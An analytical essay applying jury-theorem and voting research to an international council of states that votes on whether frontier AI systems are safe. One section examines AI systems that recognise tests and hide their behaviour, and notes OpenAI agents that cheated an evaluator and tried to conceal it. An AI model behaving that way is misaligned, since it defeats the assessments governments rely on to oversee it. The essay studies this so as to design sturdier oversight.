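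Somebody also has to judge how competent each state is. *Beyond Condorcet* (Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues, 2011) proposes estimating expertise from past votes, but a new council has none. Shapley and Grofman suggest having voters rate one another, which seems a poor idea among rivals. Dietrich shows that if voters report probabilities instead of yes or no, the best rule needs no separate competence figures, because a well-informed voter will report a probability further from 50%. Starting from even odds, reports of 90%, 60% and 60% based on separate evidence combine to 9 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 20 to 1. This rule suits a ballot that asks for estimates, and it avoids the excessive pessimism of the median. But it rewards overconfidence, because a state that reports 99.9% gets more than three times the weight of one that reports 90%, whether or not it knows more.

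Votes may have to count equally anyway. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) mentions two reasons: the group may need to keep votes confidential, or it may choose its voting rule before anyone knows who the members will be. For states, a third reason is that few governments would sign a treaty that ranked their judgment below a neighbour's.

The accuracy lost by giving states equal votes depends on how much the states differ in judgment. In *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007) consider a committee in which two members have a 0.65 chance of judging correctly and three have a 0.8 chance, and one answer has a 60% prior chance of being right. The best weighted rule gives the weaker members half a vote each and is right 90.2% of the time. The best rule with equal votes, a simple majority, is right 89.0%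 of the time. A council of roughly comparable states loses almost no accuracy by giving them equal votes, and could put its effort into setting the required majority. Where one state knows far more than the rest, as in the example with eight states at 0.55, equal votes lower accuracy by nineteen percentage points.

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich found that abstention can recover the loss in their example. A weaker member might vote yes when its evidence favours yes but abstain when it favours no, which in effect halves the weight of its vote. Delegates with little evidence of their own could do something similar if their governments let them.

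### When more voters make the council worse

If competence falls below one half, the theorem's conclusion reverses, and adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Each added pair of voters is more likely to overturn a right decision than to correct a wrong one. Nine states with a competence of 0.4 would reach the right answer by simple majority 27% of the time, and ninety-nine such states only about 2% of the time.

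A voter who is usually wrong can still be informative. In an example adapted from Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, a very cautious state accepts only a third of safe systems and a quarter of unsafe ones. If three quarters of proposed systems are safe, the state is wrong 56% of the time. But it is more likely to accept a safe system than an unsafe one, so its yes vote is still evidence of safety. The council can correct for a known bias like this by adjusting the required majority. The problem is more serious when unsafe systems look safer than safe ones.

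That could happen if a system behaved well only when tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who usually judge well may be wrong more often than right in some kinds of case, such as trials with "seemingly honest but lying witnesses". An AI system that recognises a test and hides what it would otherwise do is like such a witness, and it misleads every state that tests it in the same way.

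Suppose, as an invented example, that one in five unsafe systems hides its behaviour, and each state recognises such a system as unsafe only 10% of the time. The states recognise the other unsafe systems 85% of the time, so their average competence on unsafe systems is still 0.7, the same as on safe ones. From the averages alone, we would expect a simple majority to approve 9.9% of unsafe systems, but it would actually approve 20%. Adding states could never bring that below 20%, because a large council would approve almost every system that hides its behaviour. Requiring eight votes would reduce false approvals only to 15%, compared with 0.04% if all unsafe systems were equally easy to spot.

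In this example, a unanimous yes vote is even a bad sign. If exactly five states vote yes, the chance that the system is safe is about 97%, but if all nine do, it is about 34%, because safe systems rarely win every vote while systems that hide their behaviour often do. This assumes that a hiding system passes 90% of inspections and a safe one only 70%, which is plausible if the hiding system aims specifically at passing and the safe one makes ordinary mistakes that worry inspectors. If both passed equally often, unanimity would no longer count against a system, but no number of votes could distinguish a hiding system from a safe one.

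Nobody knows what share of advanced systems would hide their behaviour, or how well they would do it. The worry is more than theoretical, because OpenAI agents have cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal it, though investigators did find out. Members' average competence across all AI systems seems unlikely to be below one half, since many failures are easy to see. But their competence could be low on the systems that matter most, and this wouldn't show in the average. A council should therefore find out how often its members catch systems deliberately trained to hide a fault before it sets the required majority. If they rarely catch them, the council needs evidence that doesn't depend on how a system behaves under test.

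### Who pays for the evidence

So far we have assumed that each state receives its signal without effort. In practice, an assessment takes scarce engineers, computing time and months of work, and it benefits every state, including those that did not contribute. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, describes the evidence that committee members gather as a public good, so members gather less of it than would be best for the group.

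Suppose a wrong decision of either kind would cost each of the nine states $1 billion, and each state's assessment costs $50 million. When all nine assess the system, the council is right about 90% of the time. If one state skipped its assessment, accuracy would fall by 2.7 points, to about 87%. That drop would cost the state an expected $27 million, less than the $50 million it saves by skipping, but it would cost the nine states together $245 million.

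Once one state has stopped assessing, another can stop without loss. Eight yes-or-no signals are no more accurate than seven, because the eighth can create a tie but cannot reverse a decision. With seven assessors left, a state that stops loses an expected $37 million, which is still less than the assessment costs. The process ends at five assessors, because stopping would then lose a state $53 million, more than the assessment costs. If the other four states abstain, the council is right 84% of the time.

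Koriyama and Szentes (2009), in *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, analyse this temptation in a committee whose members all want the right decision. Only so many members will make the effort to gather evidence, which limits the best size for the committee. Choosing too large a committee does little harm: even at its worst, it does better than a committee two members smaller than the ideal. But their proof requires the value of an extra signal to shrink smoothly as signals accumulate, and they show that yes-or-no signals fail this condition. With such signals, even assessments that take no effort may not help. If one state is known to have investigated, a second gains nothing by being the only other state to investigate, so all the others may follow the first. The finding that oversized committees do little harm is more likely to apply where states' evidence comes in degrees,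 as it would on a ballot that asks for probabilities.

The fixed costs of testing also matter. As Koriyama and Szentes recount, César Martinelli showed in 2006 that a very large committee can still get the right answer if each member can become slightly more accurate at almost no cost. Testing a frontier model is unlikely to work that way, because a state must pay for staff, security clearances and access before it learns anything.

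The voting rule also affects whether states investigate. Persico found that requiring near-unanimity to change the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough, because a state's assessment matters only when its vote decides the result. If approval needs all nine votes and the system is safe, the other eight states all vote yes just 6% of the time at a competence of 0.7, so a state's assessment usually won't affect the result. At a competence of 0.95, the other eight all vote yes 66% of the time. A council that wants to require a very high majority should therefore first make sure that its members can test systems well.

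Organisers could try to choose a rule that encourages effort, even if it makes less good use of the results. *Committee Design in the Presence of Communication* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2004) finds that the best design may do this. A council could also have fewer states do the work and pay them for it. *Appointed learning for the common good* (2022) finds that, under majority rule, the best committee is small when full learning is possible, though it should never have just one member, and that paying members can lead them to learn more.

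Rivalry might lead states to gather more evidence. Persico's committee members are identical, but Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, studies members with opposed leanings and finds that, under a given voting rule, a more polarised committee gathers more information. A government that distrusts the developer's country has a reason to pay for its own tests. Friendly states with small institutes are probably the most tempted to save the money, since they can borrow a trusted ally's findings and vote honestly on them. Such a vote adds to the count but rests on evidence the council already has.

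## Correcting the count for shared experts and shared evidence

Nine honest votes provide nine votes' worth of evidence only if the states make their mistakes independently. A state that borrows an ally's findings clearly does not, but states can also make the same mistakes without copying anyone.

### How states come to share mistakes

Agreement between states is a problem when a mistake by one makes the same mistake by another more likely, but not when both vote yes because a system really is safe.

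Two experts who studied in the same department and worked for the same company probably learned to look for the same warning signs, and to overlook the same others, even if they now advise different governments. A government that consults twenty experts from one laboratory also gets fewer than twenty independent judgments. If five governments trust the same adviser, one mistake by that adviser can affect five votes. Many states would also rely on the same developer's test results. Institutes with thousands of test transcripts to read will probably use language models to grade them, and because only a few companies make the best models, many institutes may rely on the same one.

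The right correction depends on how many states a mistake affects. Shared training affects only some of the states, so the council can compare their votes with the others'. But a misleading report from the developer reaches all nine, so comparing votes won't reveal it.

### Nine states and three expert communities

The usual correction replaces the number of votes with an effective number. Take n states whose errors have an average correlation of r, where 0 means that the errors are independent and 1 means that the states always err together. Then:

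> effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The reasoning comes from survey sampling. The share of states that judge correctly varies from one system to the next, and if their errors are independent, the variance of that share is inversely proportional to n. Correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the formula divides n by this factor to get the number of independent votes that would give the same variance. If r is 0.1, nine votes count as five independent ones. Adding members soon helps very little, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand-member committee with a correlation of 0.1, which is equivalent to about ten independent voters.

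Suppose the nine states follow three expert communities, with three states in each. States in the same community always vote alike, and each community is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Each state shares its community with two of the other eight, so the average correlation between votes is 0.25 and the effective number of votes is three. A simple majority needs two of the three communities and is right 78% of the time, compared with 90% if all nine states voted independently.

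Stricter rules lose even more of their protection. Eight yes votes now require a yes from all three communities, and all three will wrongly judge an unsafe system to be safe 2.7% of the time, compared with 0.04% for eight or more of nine states that err independently. Starting from even odds, even a unanimous yes counts as only three signals and raises the odds that the system is safe to about 13 to 1, so a council with a 1% risk limit could never approve anything.

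The formula matches how much the share of correct votes varies, but it can miss differences in how often the majority is right when communities are unequal in size. If the communities had four, four and one members, any two would still form a majority, and accuracy would stay at 78%. If they had five, two and two, the largest would decide every vote by itself, and accuracy would drop to 70%. Yet both councils have an average correlation of one third and about 2.5 effective votes. As Braha and de Aguiar (2026) recount in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, Serguei Kaniovski made the general point in 2010 that voters' competence and the correlation between pairs of them are not enough to determine how often the majority is right.

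Average competence can be just as misleading. *More, better or different?* (2024) compares three voters who each have a competence of 0.7 with three whose competences are 1, 1 and 0.1. The average is the same, but the second group never errs because two of its voters are always right and form a majority.

### When the evidence misleads everyone

When only one of several separate communities makes a mistake, the others can outvote it, but this protection is lost if all nine states rely on the same evidence. Suppose each state independently interprets the same test results from the developer. Four times in five the results give a fair picture, and each state has a competence of 0.8. One time in five they are misleading, and each state's competence drops to 0.3, so average competence is still 0.7.

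A simple majority of the nine is then right about 80% of the time, and adding states barely changes this. Accuracy peaks just under 81% with thirteen members and then falls back to 80%, because a very large council is almost always wrong when the evidence misleads. Requiring eight votes of nine leaves a 3.9% chance of a false approval. Nearly all of that chance comes from cases where the evidence misleads, in which each state has a 70% chance of seeing "looks safe" when the system is unsafe.

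| Nine states with an average competence of 0.7 | Independent errors | Three communities | Shared evidence that sometimes misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority is right | 90% | 78% | 80% |
| False approval, eight votes required | 0.04% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| False refusal, eight votes required | 80% | 66% | 65% |
| Odds of safety after nine yes votes | 2,050 to 1 | 13 to 1 | 13 to 1 |

Juries have long had this problem, because all jurors hear the same witnesses. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's theorem requires the latest common cause of the votes to be the fact being judged. In courtrooms and many expert panels, the latest common cause is instead the body of evidence that everyone sees. Dietrich and List prove that as a jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that this evidence is not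 misleading.

They also prove that if the standard of "no reasonable doubt" is strict enough, even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to meet it. A council's risk limit is a standard of this kind. Suppose misleading results were as persuasive as sound ones, so that competence fell to 0.2 when they misled. Starting from even odds, no number of yes votes could then raise the odds of safety above 4 to 1. A council with a risk limit below 20% could therefore never approve a system on votes alone.

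### When dependence is harmless, or even helps

*Odds Law* proves that shared circumstances cap a large group's accuracy only if they sometimes push its members' competence below one half. Suppose the evidence never misleads but is often thin, so that each state has a competence of 0.55 in 64% of cases and about 0.97 in the rest. The average competence is still 0.7 and the correlation is 0.19, as in the council with misleading evidence. Nine states would be right 76% of the time, slightly less often than that council. But ninety-nine would be right about 90% of the time, and accuracy would keep rising towards certainty as more joined. A council that knew only its average competence and correlation therefore couldn't tell whether to recruit more members.

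Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority is still more accurate than its average member if the average correlation is low enough. For states with equal competence p, Cantelli's inequality, a standard bound in probability theory, guarantees that the majority is more accurate than a single state if the effective number of votes exceeds p² / (p − ½)². At a competence of 0.9, that requires just over five effective votes, so nine states can have an average correlation of nearly 0.1. At 0.7 it requires more than twelve, which nine states can't reach even if their errors are independent. The condition is demanding because it is sufficient for every pattern of dependence. A majority can beat its members without meeting it, as the council with three equal communities does with only three effective votes.

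*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extends Ladha's result to many voting rules for very large groups. A suitable rule becomes almost certain to find the right answer if the average covariance between voters, an unscaled version of correlation, shrinks towards zero as the group grows. This can happen even if voters influence their neighbours or deliberate together, provided the network isn't too densely connected and nobody has too much influence. An expanding council probably wouldn't meet the covariance condition, because few people can evaluate a frontier model. If new members spread themselves evenly over three existing communities, the effective number of votes stays at three. A council of states should probably expect no more than the more modest result of Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann (2013), which Pivato also describes. They found that when voters share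 causes of error, a large committee's reliability can be good but not perfect.

Another model of dependence has an opinion leader, such as an adviser whom every government consults. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) analyses a version in which voters have independent private evidence and their votes are correlated through the leader's choice. Suppose each of the nine states follows the same adviser half the time and its own signal otherwise, and the adviser's competence is also 0.7. The average correlation is 0.25, the same as with three equal communities, but the majority is right only 75% of the time, and a much larger council would be right only about 70% of the time, like the adviser alone. If the states followed the adviser less than two sevenths of the time, each would still be more likely right than wrong when the adviser erred, so a large council could outvote the adviser's mistakes.

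A good adviser can improve the states' collective judgment even though she makes their votes less independent. According to Pivato, David Estlund showed in 1994 that opinion leaders can make a majority more reliable under certain conditions. If the adviser in the example had a competence of 0.9, the nine states would be right 91% of the time, slightly more often than if they had ignored her.

Negative correlation, where one state tends to be right when another is wrong, is better still. If three states each have a competence of 0.7 but different blind spots, so that their errors never coincide, at most one is ever wrong and the majority is always right. According to Braha and de Aguiar, Ladha also showed that negative dependence between groups can raise accuracy even when some voters know little. This is a reason to include a state whose experts come from a different research tradition, even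 if they are somewhat less skilled.

### How alike AI judges and experts are

No council has voted on adequacy, so there is no voting record to calculate r from for states. The closest measurements come from language models acting as judges, because researchers can ask them thousands of questions with known answers. The results also matter directly to any state that uses such models in its assessments.

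Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72% of the time, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, although independence would predict fewer than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Differences in difficulty between the questions explained only about 7% of the shortfall.

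Newer and better models may be more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. On a general test, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. On a set of safety-related comparisons, the correlation was 0.60, and the three models' majority was right 68% of the time, no better than their individual average of 71%.

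Choosing models from different companies doesn't reliably solve this. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judge configurations to check product labels for online shops, did find a lower correlation across model families (0.34) than within them (0.53). Its 21 judges were still equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes.

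The same experiments show why a council shouldn't simply maximise the effective number of votes. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six frontier ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. Majority decisions can get worse even as the measured correlation falls, if the errors are concentrated in one vulnerable group of judges.

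These tasks are short, whereas a safety assessment takes months and involves people, so 0.4 or 0.6 is not an estimate of the correlation between states. But the results show that judges built separately by several companies can still have very similar blind spots.

For human experts, the evidence is less direct. In a 2016 survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues found that respondents from Asia gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 30 years, while North Americans gave the same chance for 74 years. The two forecasts can't both be right, so researchers in at least one region shared a large error. But the question was about timing, and people who disagree about dates may still judge a particular safety case the same way.

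Safety institutes share methods as well as training. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024, and the British institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. This cooperation probably makes each institute more competent, but a flaw in a shared test could affect every institute that uses it. Two votes based on a joint evaluation may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

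### The UN panel as a common source

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the clearest existing example of one source serving many states. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026. According to the UN's *FAQ*, no nationality may have more than two members, and the panel gives its assessments to all member states at the same time. Mila, the Montreal research institute that co-chair Yoshua Bengio founded, reports that the co-chairs described the first report as a common baseline for governments everywhere. A state with no institute of its own gains a great deal from this, but if thirty such states voted as the panel's report suggested, the council would have counted one judgment thirty times.

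The limit on nationalities makes the panel more diverse in citizenship than in professional background. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists two members for the United States, but at least nine others have posts at American universities or companies. The members listed for Senegal and Latvia both teach at Princeton, for instance, and the one listed for Iran teaches at Carnegie Mellon. Four of the forty have their main jobs at large American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Counting nationalities would therefore overstate how many separate communities the panel draws on, although having the same employer doesn't prove that members make the same errors, and these people work in quite different fields.

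Other international assessments overlap with it. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose advisory panel consists of nominees from 30 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The nominees advise on its content and then promote its findings in their own countries. Agreement between the two reports would therefore give a delegate less confirmation than she might think.

Developers' evidence can also reach a state by two routes. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the panel warned about developers assessing their own systems but relied heavily on developers' evidence for its own claims about what AI can do. A state that read a developer's test results and then the panel's report could easily count the same tests twice.

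The quality of a common source matters more as more states depend on it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its September brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as an "advance unedited version". The Council on Foreign Relations notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the panel's annual reports, and even those appear far faster than the UN climate panel's assessments, which take six or seven years. The speed is understandable because the field moves quickly, but a mistake in a brief would reach every government at once.

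The panel's funding has raised a different concern. Tucker and colleagues list its named funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. They found no published amounts or conditions and no declarations of individual members' interests, though they stress that this is not evidence of capture. Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism, has also received Omidyar money, which suggests that the field has few funders. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Ukraine expressed concern about a potential conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints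 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The UN has responded partly by acknowledging the problem, as Ahmed's headline indicates. As safeguards, it says that panel members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. It also says that it neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings. Tucker and colleagues want more, including published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules for when members must step aside, and pooled funding that no single government can tie to a particular report.

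These measures would help states decide how far to trust the panel, but they wouldn't make the states' votes more independent. Even an impartial panel can be wrong, and every state that relies on it will then make the same mistake.

### Keeping judgments separate

The most direct remedy is to give states different evidence. The council could assign them different tests, or have some of them finish their own assessment before they see the developer's results. Each state would then know less, but the council's vote might still be more accurate. Suppose separation lowered every state's competence from 0.7 to 0.65 but made their errors independent. A simple majority would be right 83% of the time, compared with 78% for three equal communities at 0.7. The gain disappears if the separate tests share a weakness, for example if the system recognised all of them as tests. Separate access also costs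 more and gives more people the chance to leak or steal a valuable model.

States should also write down their judgments before they discuss them. Discussion can correct mistakes and spread evidence that only one state has. But it can also make a group less accurate by leading members to overcount widely shared evidence, as Dietrich and Spiekermann found in a 2025 paper summarised by Braha and de Aguiar.

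The overcounting can be severe if the council combines probabilities by multiplying odds. Suppose nine states each run one test, and only three of the tests are favourable. All nine states also read the same favourable report, which is as reliable as one test. If the council counts each of these ten pieces of evidence once, the chance that the system is safe is 16%. But if every state includes the report in its own estimate and the council multiplies the nine resulting odds, the report is counted nine times and the chance appears to be 99.4%. A council could avoid this by asking each state for one estimate based only on its own tests and another that includes the shared material.

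Discussion can make a majority less accurate even when there is no evidence to overcount. Braha and de Aguiar model voters who start with no information and repeatedly copy one another or a few committed leaders. In their illustration, three leaders favour the right answer and two the wrong one. If nine voters each consulted only the leaders, the majority would be right 73% of the time. If they also copied one another, the figure would fall to 66%, even though each voter would still be right 60% of the time. In their simulations, accuracy was lower when a few highly connected voters influenced many others, and higher when voters mostly influenced their neighbours. A council whose members all consult the same two large institutes resembles the less accurate arrangement.

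Voting one after another creates a similar risk. Suppose the nine states have independent signals and vote aloud in turn, each choosing the answer it thinks more likely given its own signal and the votes so far. If the first two vote yes, the third should vote yes whatever its own signal, because two signals outweigh one. The fourth knows this, so it learns nothing from the third vote and does the same. Economists call this an informational cascade, following work by Sushil Bikhchandani and colleagues in 1992.

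The first two states will agree 58% of the time, and the other seven votes then add no evidence. If a state follows its own signal when the evidence is evenly balanced, simple majority is right 84% of the time instead of 90%. The damage to an eight-vote rule is far greater, since it would approve about 13% of unsafe systems instead of 0.04%. This happens even though every state votes honestly and makes the best use of what it knows, because a state that follows the earlier votes doesn't reveal its own signal.

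Simultaneous ballots prevent this. In 2007, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) switched its advisory committees of outside experts on new drugs from sequential to simultaneous voting. Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord studied these committees and found evidence that members who voted in sequence had followed earlier votes against their own assessments. Governments would be harder to isolate than individual experts. A delegate may arrive with instructions that her government has already discussed with its allies, in which case the cascade has happened before the ballot opens. Sealed written judgments help only if states submit them before those discussions start.

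When states can't avoid sharing experts, the council can count their votes differently. According to Pivato, Guillermo Owen argued in 1986 that an indirect vote by groups can be more reliable than a direct vote if voters within groups are correlated. In the council whose communities have five, two and two members, giving each community one vote raises accuracy from 70% to 78%. The council could do this by dividing each state's vote by the number of states in its community.

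Applying the correction when it isn't needed would do less harm than omitting it when it is. If all nine states were in fact independent, the same weights would lower the council's accuracy from 90% to 88%, with ties settled by a coin toss. But weights can't replace evidence that nobody gathered. In Kohli's experiments, established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one, even when given the correct answers.

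The vote of each state in the community of five would count for only a fifth as much, which few governments would accept. A milder rule keeps the votes equal but requires the yes votes to come from at least two communities. With communities of five, two and two members and a simple majority, this rule would cut false approvals from 30% to 15% and raise false refusals from 30% to 36%.

Either rule needs a list of communities, and nationality or alliance would be a poor guide to who makes the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which judges err together. The council could do this by having every state assess systems with known faults. But with thirty such systems, the estimated correlation between any two states' errors would typically be off by nearly 0.2, enough to make it hard to tell independent states from ones that share many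 errors. The council would therefore have to rely partly on what governments say about where their experts trained and whom they consulted, and a government that wants approval has a reason to describe its experts as more independent than they are.

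## Working out what each state wants from the answer

How much risk a government will accept depends on what it stands to gain and lose from the council's answer. Those stakes also indicate which governments have a reason to skew their estimates or exaggerate their experts' independence.

### How sure a state needs to be

Let G be what a state gains if the council approves a system that turns out to be safe, and L what it loses if the council approves one that turns out to be unsafe. Both are measured against what would happen after a refusal. If p is the probability that the system is safe, approval is worth pG − (1 − p)L to the state, which is positive when

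> p > L / (L + G)

The right-hand side is the state's approval threshold, the probability of safety above which it wants approval. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G, so a small country and a large one can have the same threshold even though the large one has far more at stake.

In an invented example, every state would lose 90 if control of the system were lost. The leader, where the developer is based, would gain 10 from a safe system, and a follower that buys some of the system's services would gain 1. The leader's threshold is then 90/100, or 0.90, and the follower's is 90/91, or about 0.989. If both accept that the system has a 95% chance of being safe, approval is worth +5 to the leader and −3.55 to the follower. They disagree about whether to approve the system, although neither is dishonest or mistaken about the evidence.

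If the nine-state council could see all nine signals, the leader would want approval after six reports of "looks safe" and the follower only after eight. They would disagree when the count was six or seven, which would happen about 28% of the time, and 96% of the systems in that range would actually be safe. The leader would therefore have some reason to complain that cautious states were holding back good systems. The follower could reply that it faces the same loss for a tenth of the gain.

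A published risk limit of 1% would suit the follower almost perfectly, but the leader would have a reason to understate the risk whenever its honest estimate fell between 1% and 10%.

The thresholds also depend on how much harm a refusal would prevent. If a rival outside the treaty would probably build a similar system anyway, refusing might prevent only a third of the expected harm. The leader's L is then 30 instead of 90, and its threshold falls to 0.75. If refusing would prevent none of the harm, L is zero and the leader wants approval however dangerous the system looks. A treaty that outsiders can easily get around makes its members less cautious. Better enforcement can raise a state's threshold without changing its view of the system.

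L and G are hard to estimate for real countries, and the people who instruct a delegate may weigh them differently than their citizens would. For example, a minister who will leave office next year might count the chip orders in full but ignore most of the danger.

### States that want the same outcome either way

G is negative for some states. A rival might expect to lose 5 in export markets and military standing if the American system is safe, and 90, like everyone else, if it is unsafe. Approval is then bad for the rival at every value of p, so it is a partisan for refusal. A government that thinks refusal would achieve nothing is a partisan for approval.

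A very cautious state can look like a partisan. In the nine-state council, even nine honest yes votes give odds of only about 2,050 to 1, so a state with an L of 90 and a G of 0.04 would never want approval on that evidence. Better tests could persuade the cautious state, but a partisan would have to be offered something else.

Partisans can make false approvals much more common. If three of the nine states always vote yes and the other six vote honestly, a simple majority needs only two honest yes votes. When the system is unsafe, at least two of the six honest states will vote yes 58% of the time, so the rate of false approvals rises to that level from 10%.

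| Members of the council | False approval, five votes required | False refusal, five votes required | False approval, eight votes required | False refusal, eight votes required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine honest | 9.9% | 9.9% | 0.04% | 80% |
| Six honest, three always approve | 58% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 58% |
| Six honest, three always refuse | 1.1% | 58% | 0% | 100% |
| Three honest, three always approve, three always refuse | 22% | 22% | 0% | 100% |

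If three of the nine states are partisans for approval, a simple majority is right only 70% of the time, no better than a single honest state. A 5–4 vote in favour would be evidence that the system is unsafe, because only two of the six honest states would have voted yes. The chance that the system is safe would then be about 16%, compared with 70% after the same vote in an honest council.

Opposing partisans' votes cancel out, but that leaves the council with only three votes that provide evidence. If approval takes eight votes, two partisans for refusal can block every system. In MIRI's proposed council, the United States and China would each have a veto, so either could block every system alone.

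Adding members doesn't help if the newcomers include the same proportion of partisans. When a third of a large council always approves and the rest have a competence of 0.7, about 53% of members vote yes on an unsafe system, so the council approves almost every unsafe system. Under simple majority, a large council becomes reliable only if partisans on one side make up less than two sevenths of its members, or about 29%.

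If three of the six honest states always voted no, they would cancel out the three partisans' votes and cut false approvals to 22%. These three states would be ignoring their own signals to make the result more accurate. A vote is called pivotal if it changes the outcome, given how the others voted. A strategic vote is one chosen for its effect in the cases where it is pivotal, and it need not be selfish.

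### When votes still pool evidence

Where states' interests differ, it isn't obvious what counts as a successful vote. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (2023) uses the informed majority decision as its standard, meaning the option that would win if everyone knew the fact. Its model includes voters whose preference depends on the fact and voters who always want the same thing. In the council with three partisans for approval, all nine states would approve a system they knew to be safe, but only three would approve one they knew to be unsafe. The informed majority decision is therefore to approve a safe system and reject an unsafe one, though the honest states' votes often fail to produce that result. If five or more states were partisans for approval, the informed majority decision under simple majority would be to approve whether or not the system was safe, and states could reach it without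 any evidence.

The most encouraging result comes from a 1997 *Econometrica* paper by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. In their model, a large electorate almost always chooses what it would have chosen if everyone had known everything. Voters have many different thresholds for supporting an option, but stronger evidence for it makes every voter more favourable to it. Each voter considers what must be true if its own vote decides the outcome. Voters with very high or very low thresholds vote the same way whatever their evidence, while those in between use their evidence. As the electorate grows, the share of voters who use their evidence shrinks towards zero, but there are still enough of them to decide the result.

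The leader and the follower fit this model, since both favor approval more as the evidence of safety improves. So does the rival that loses 5 from a safe system and 90 from an unsafe one, because it loses less if the system is safe. But Feddersen and Pesendorfer also assumed that voters know how preferences are distributed across the electorate. They found that voting generally fails to pool the evidence fully when this distribution is uncertain, and governments would often be guessing at one another's thresholds. A council of nine may also have no state whose threshold lies between the extremes.

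*Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Odora, 2024) models a vote with only two kinds of voter. In a vote on adequacy, the voters would be states, and each AI system would have a safety level from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely beforehand. A system at 0.6 looks safe to each state with probability 0.6. Permissive states might want to approve anything above 0.3, and cautious states only systems above 0.7. Both kinds would then agree about systems below 0.3 or above 0.7 but disagree about the 40% in between. Each state is equally likely to be of either kind, and only that state knows which kind it is.

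A cautious state that sees "looks safe" still votes no, whether the other eight states vote honestly or according to their kind. Its vote matters only when the others split four to four. If they vote honestly, that split suggests a system of middling safety, and the state's own signal raises the expected level to 6/11, or about 0.55, which is well below 0.7. If they vote according to their kind, the split gives no information about the system, and the state's own signal alone gives an expected level of 0.67, which is still too low. By the same reasoning, a permissive state votes yes after seeing "looks unsafe".

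Every state therefore ignores the evidence. The result is a coin toss, even for systems so dangerous that both kinds of state would refuse them. Odora's formulas imply that honest voting in a council of nine is stable only if the chance that the two kinds disagree about a system is at most one in eleven. Once that chance reaches one in three, every state votes according to its kind. In very large electorates, voters end up doing this even if the chance is tiny.

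In a council, unlike in the model, governments would know something about which of their neighbours are cautious, and they could talk before they vote. But talking may not solve the problem, because Odora reports from a companion study that voters with partly conflicting interests generally can't all be truthful in the discussion either.

### When one state's good news is another's bad news

The results are worse when the same evidence pushes voters in opposite directions. Jaehoon Kim and Mark Fey found in 2007 that even a large electorate of such voters may fail to choose what its majority would want if it knew the facts. According to Odora, Sourav Bhattacharya found in 2013 that voting is guaranteed to pool the evidence only if the evidence pushes every voter in the same direction.

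A state on the council would have reason to vote against its signal if it wanted the system approved only if it is unsafe. A rival might hope that a faulty system will damage the leader's own networks, for example, and fear one that works. If five states vote with their signals and four such rivals vote against theirs, a simple majority gives the five the result they want only 56% of the time. All nine have used their evidence, but the rivals' votes cancel out most of the information in the other votes.

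*Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (2024) analyzes votes in which each side can coordinate. If the larger group exceeds a certain share of the electorate, it can vote in a way that produces the informed majority decision, and the other side cannot gain by changing its votes. Below that share, no stable pattern of voting exists. For a large council with a competence of 0.7, the arithmetic used for partisans suggests that the majority group needs about five sevenths of the members, since the minority could vote as a bloc for either answer. The paper also proposes another voting mechanism that can work with a smaller majority group.

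Direct opposition of this kind seems unlikely where the danger is a worldwide loss of control, because nobody gains from that. It is more plausible where a failure would be limited and mostly hurt the developer's own country. These models are therefore less of a concern for a council that votes only on severe, cross-border harm than for one that votes on whether a system is "safe" in general.

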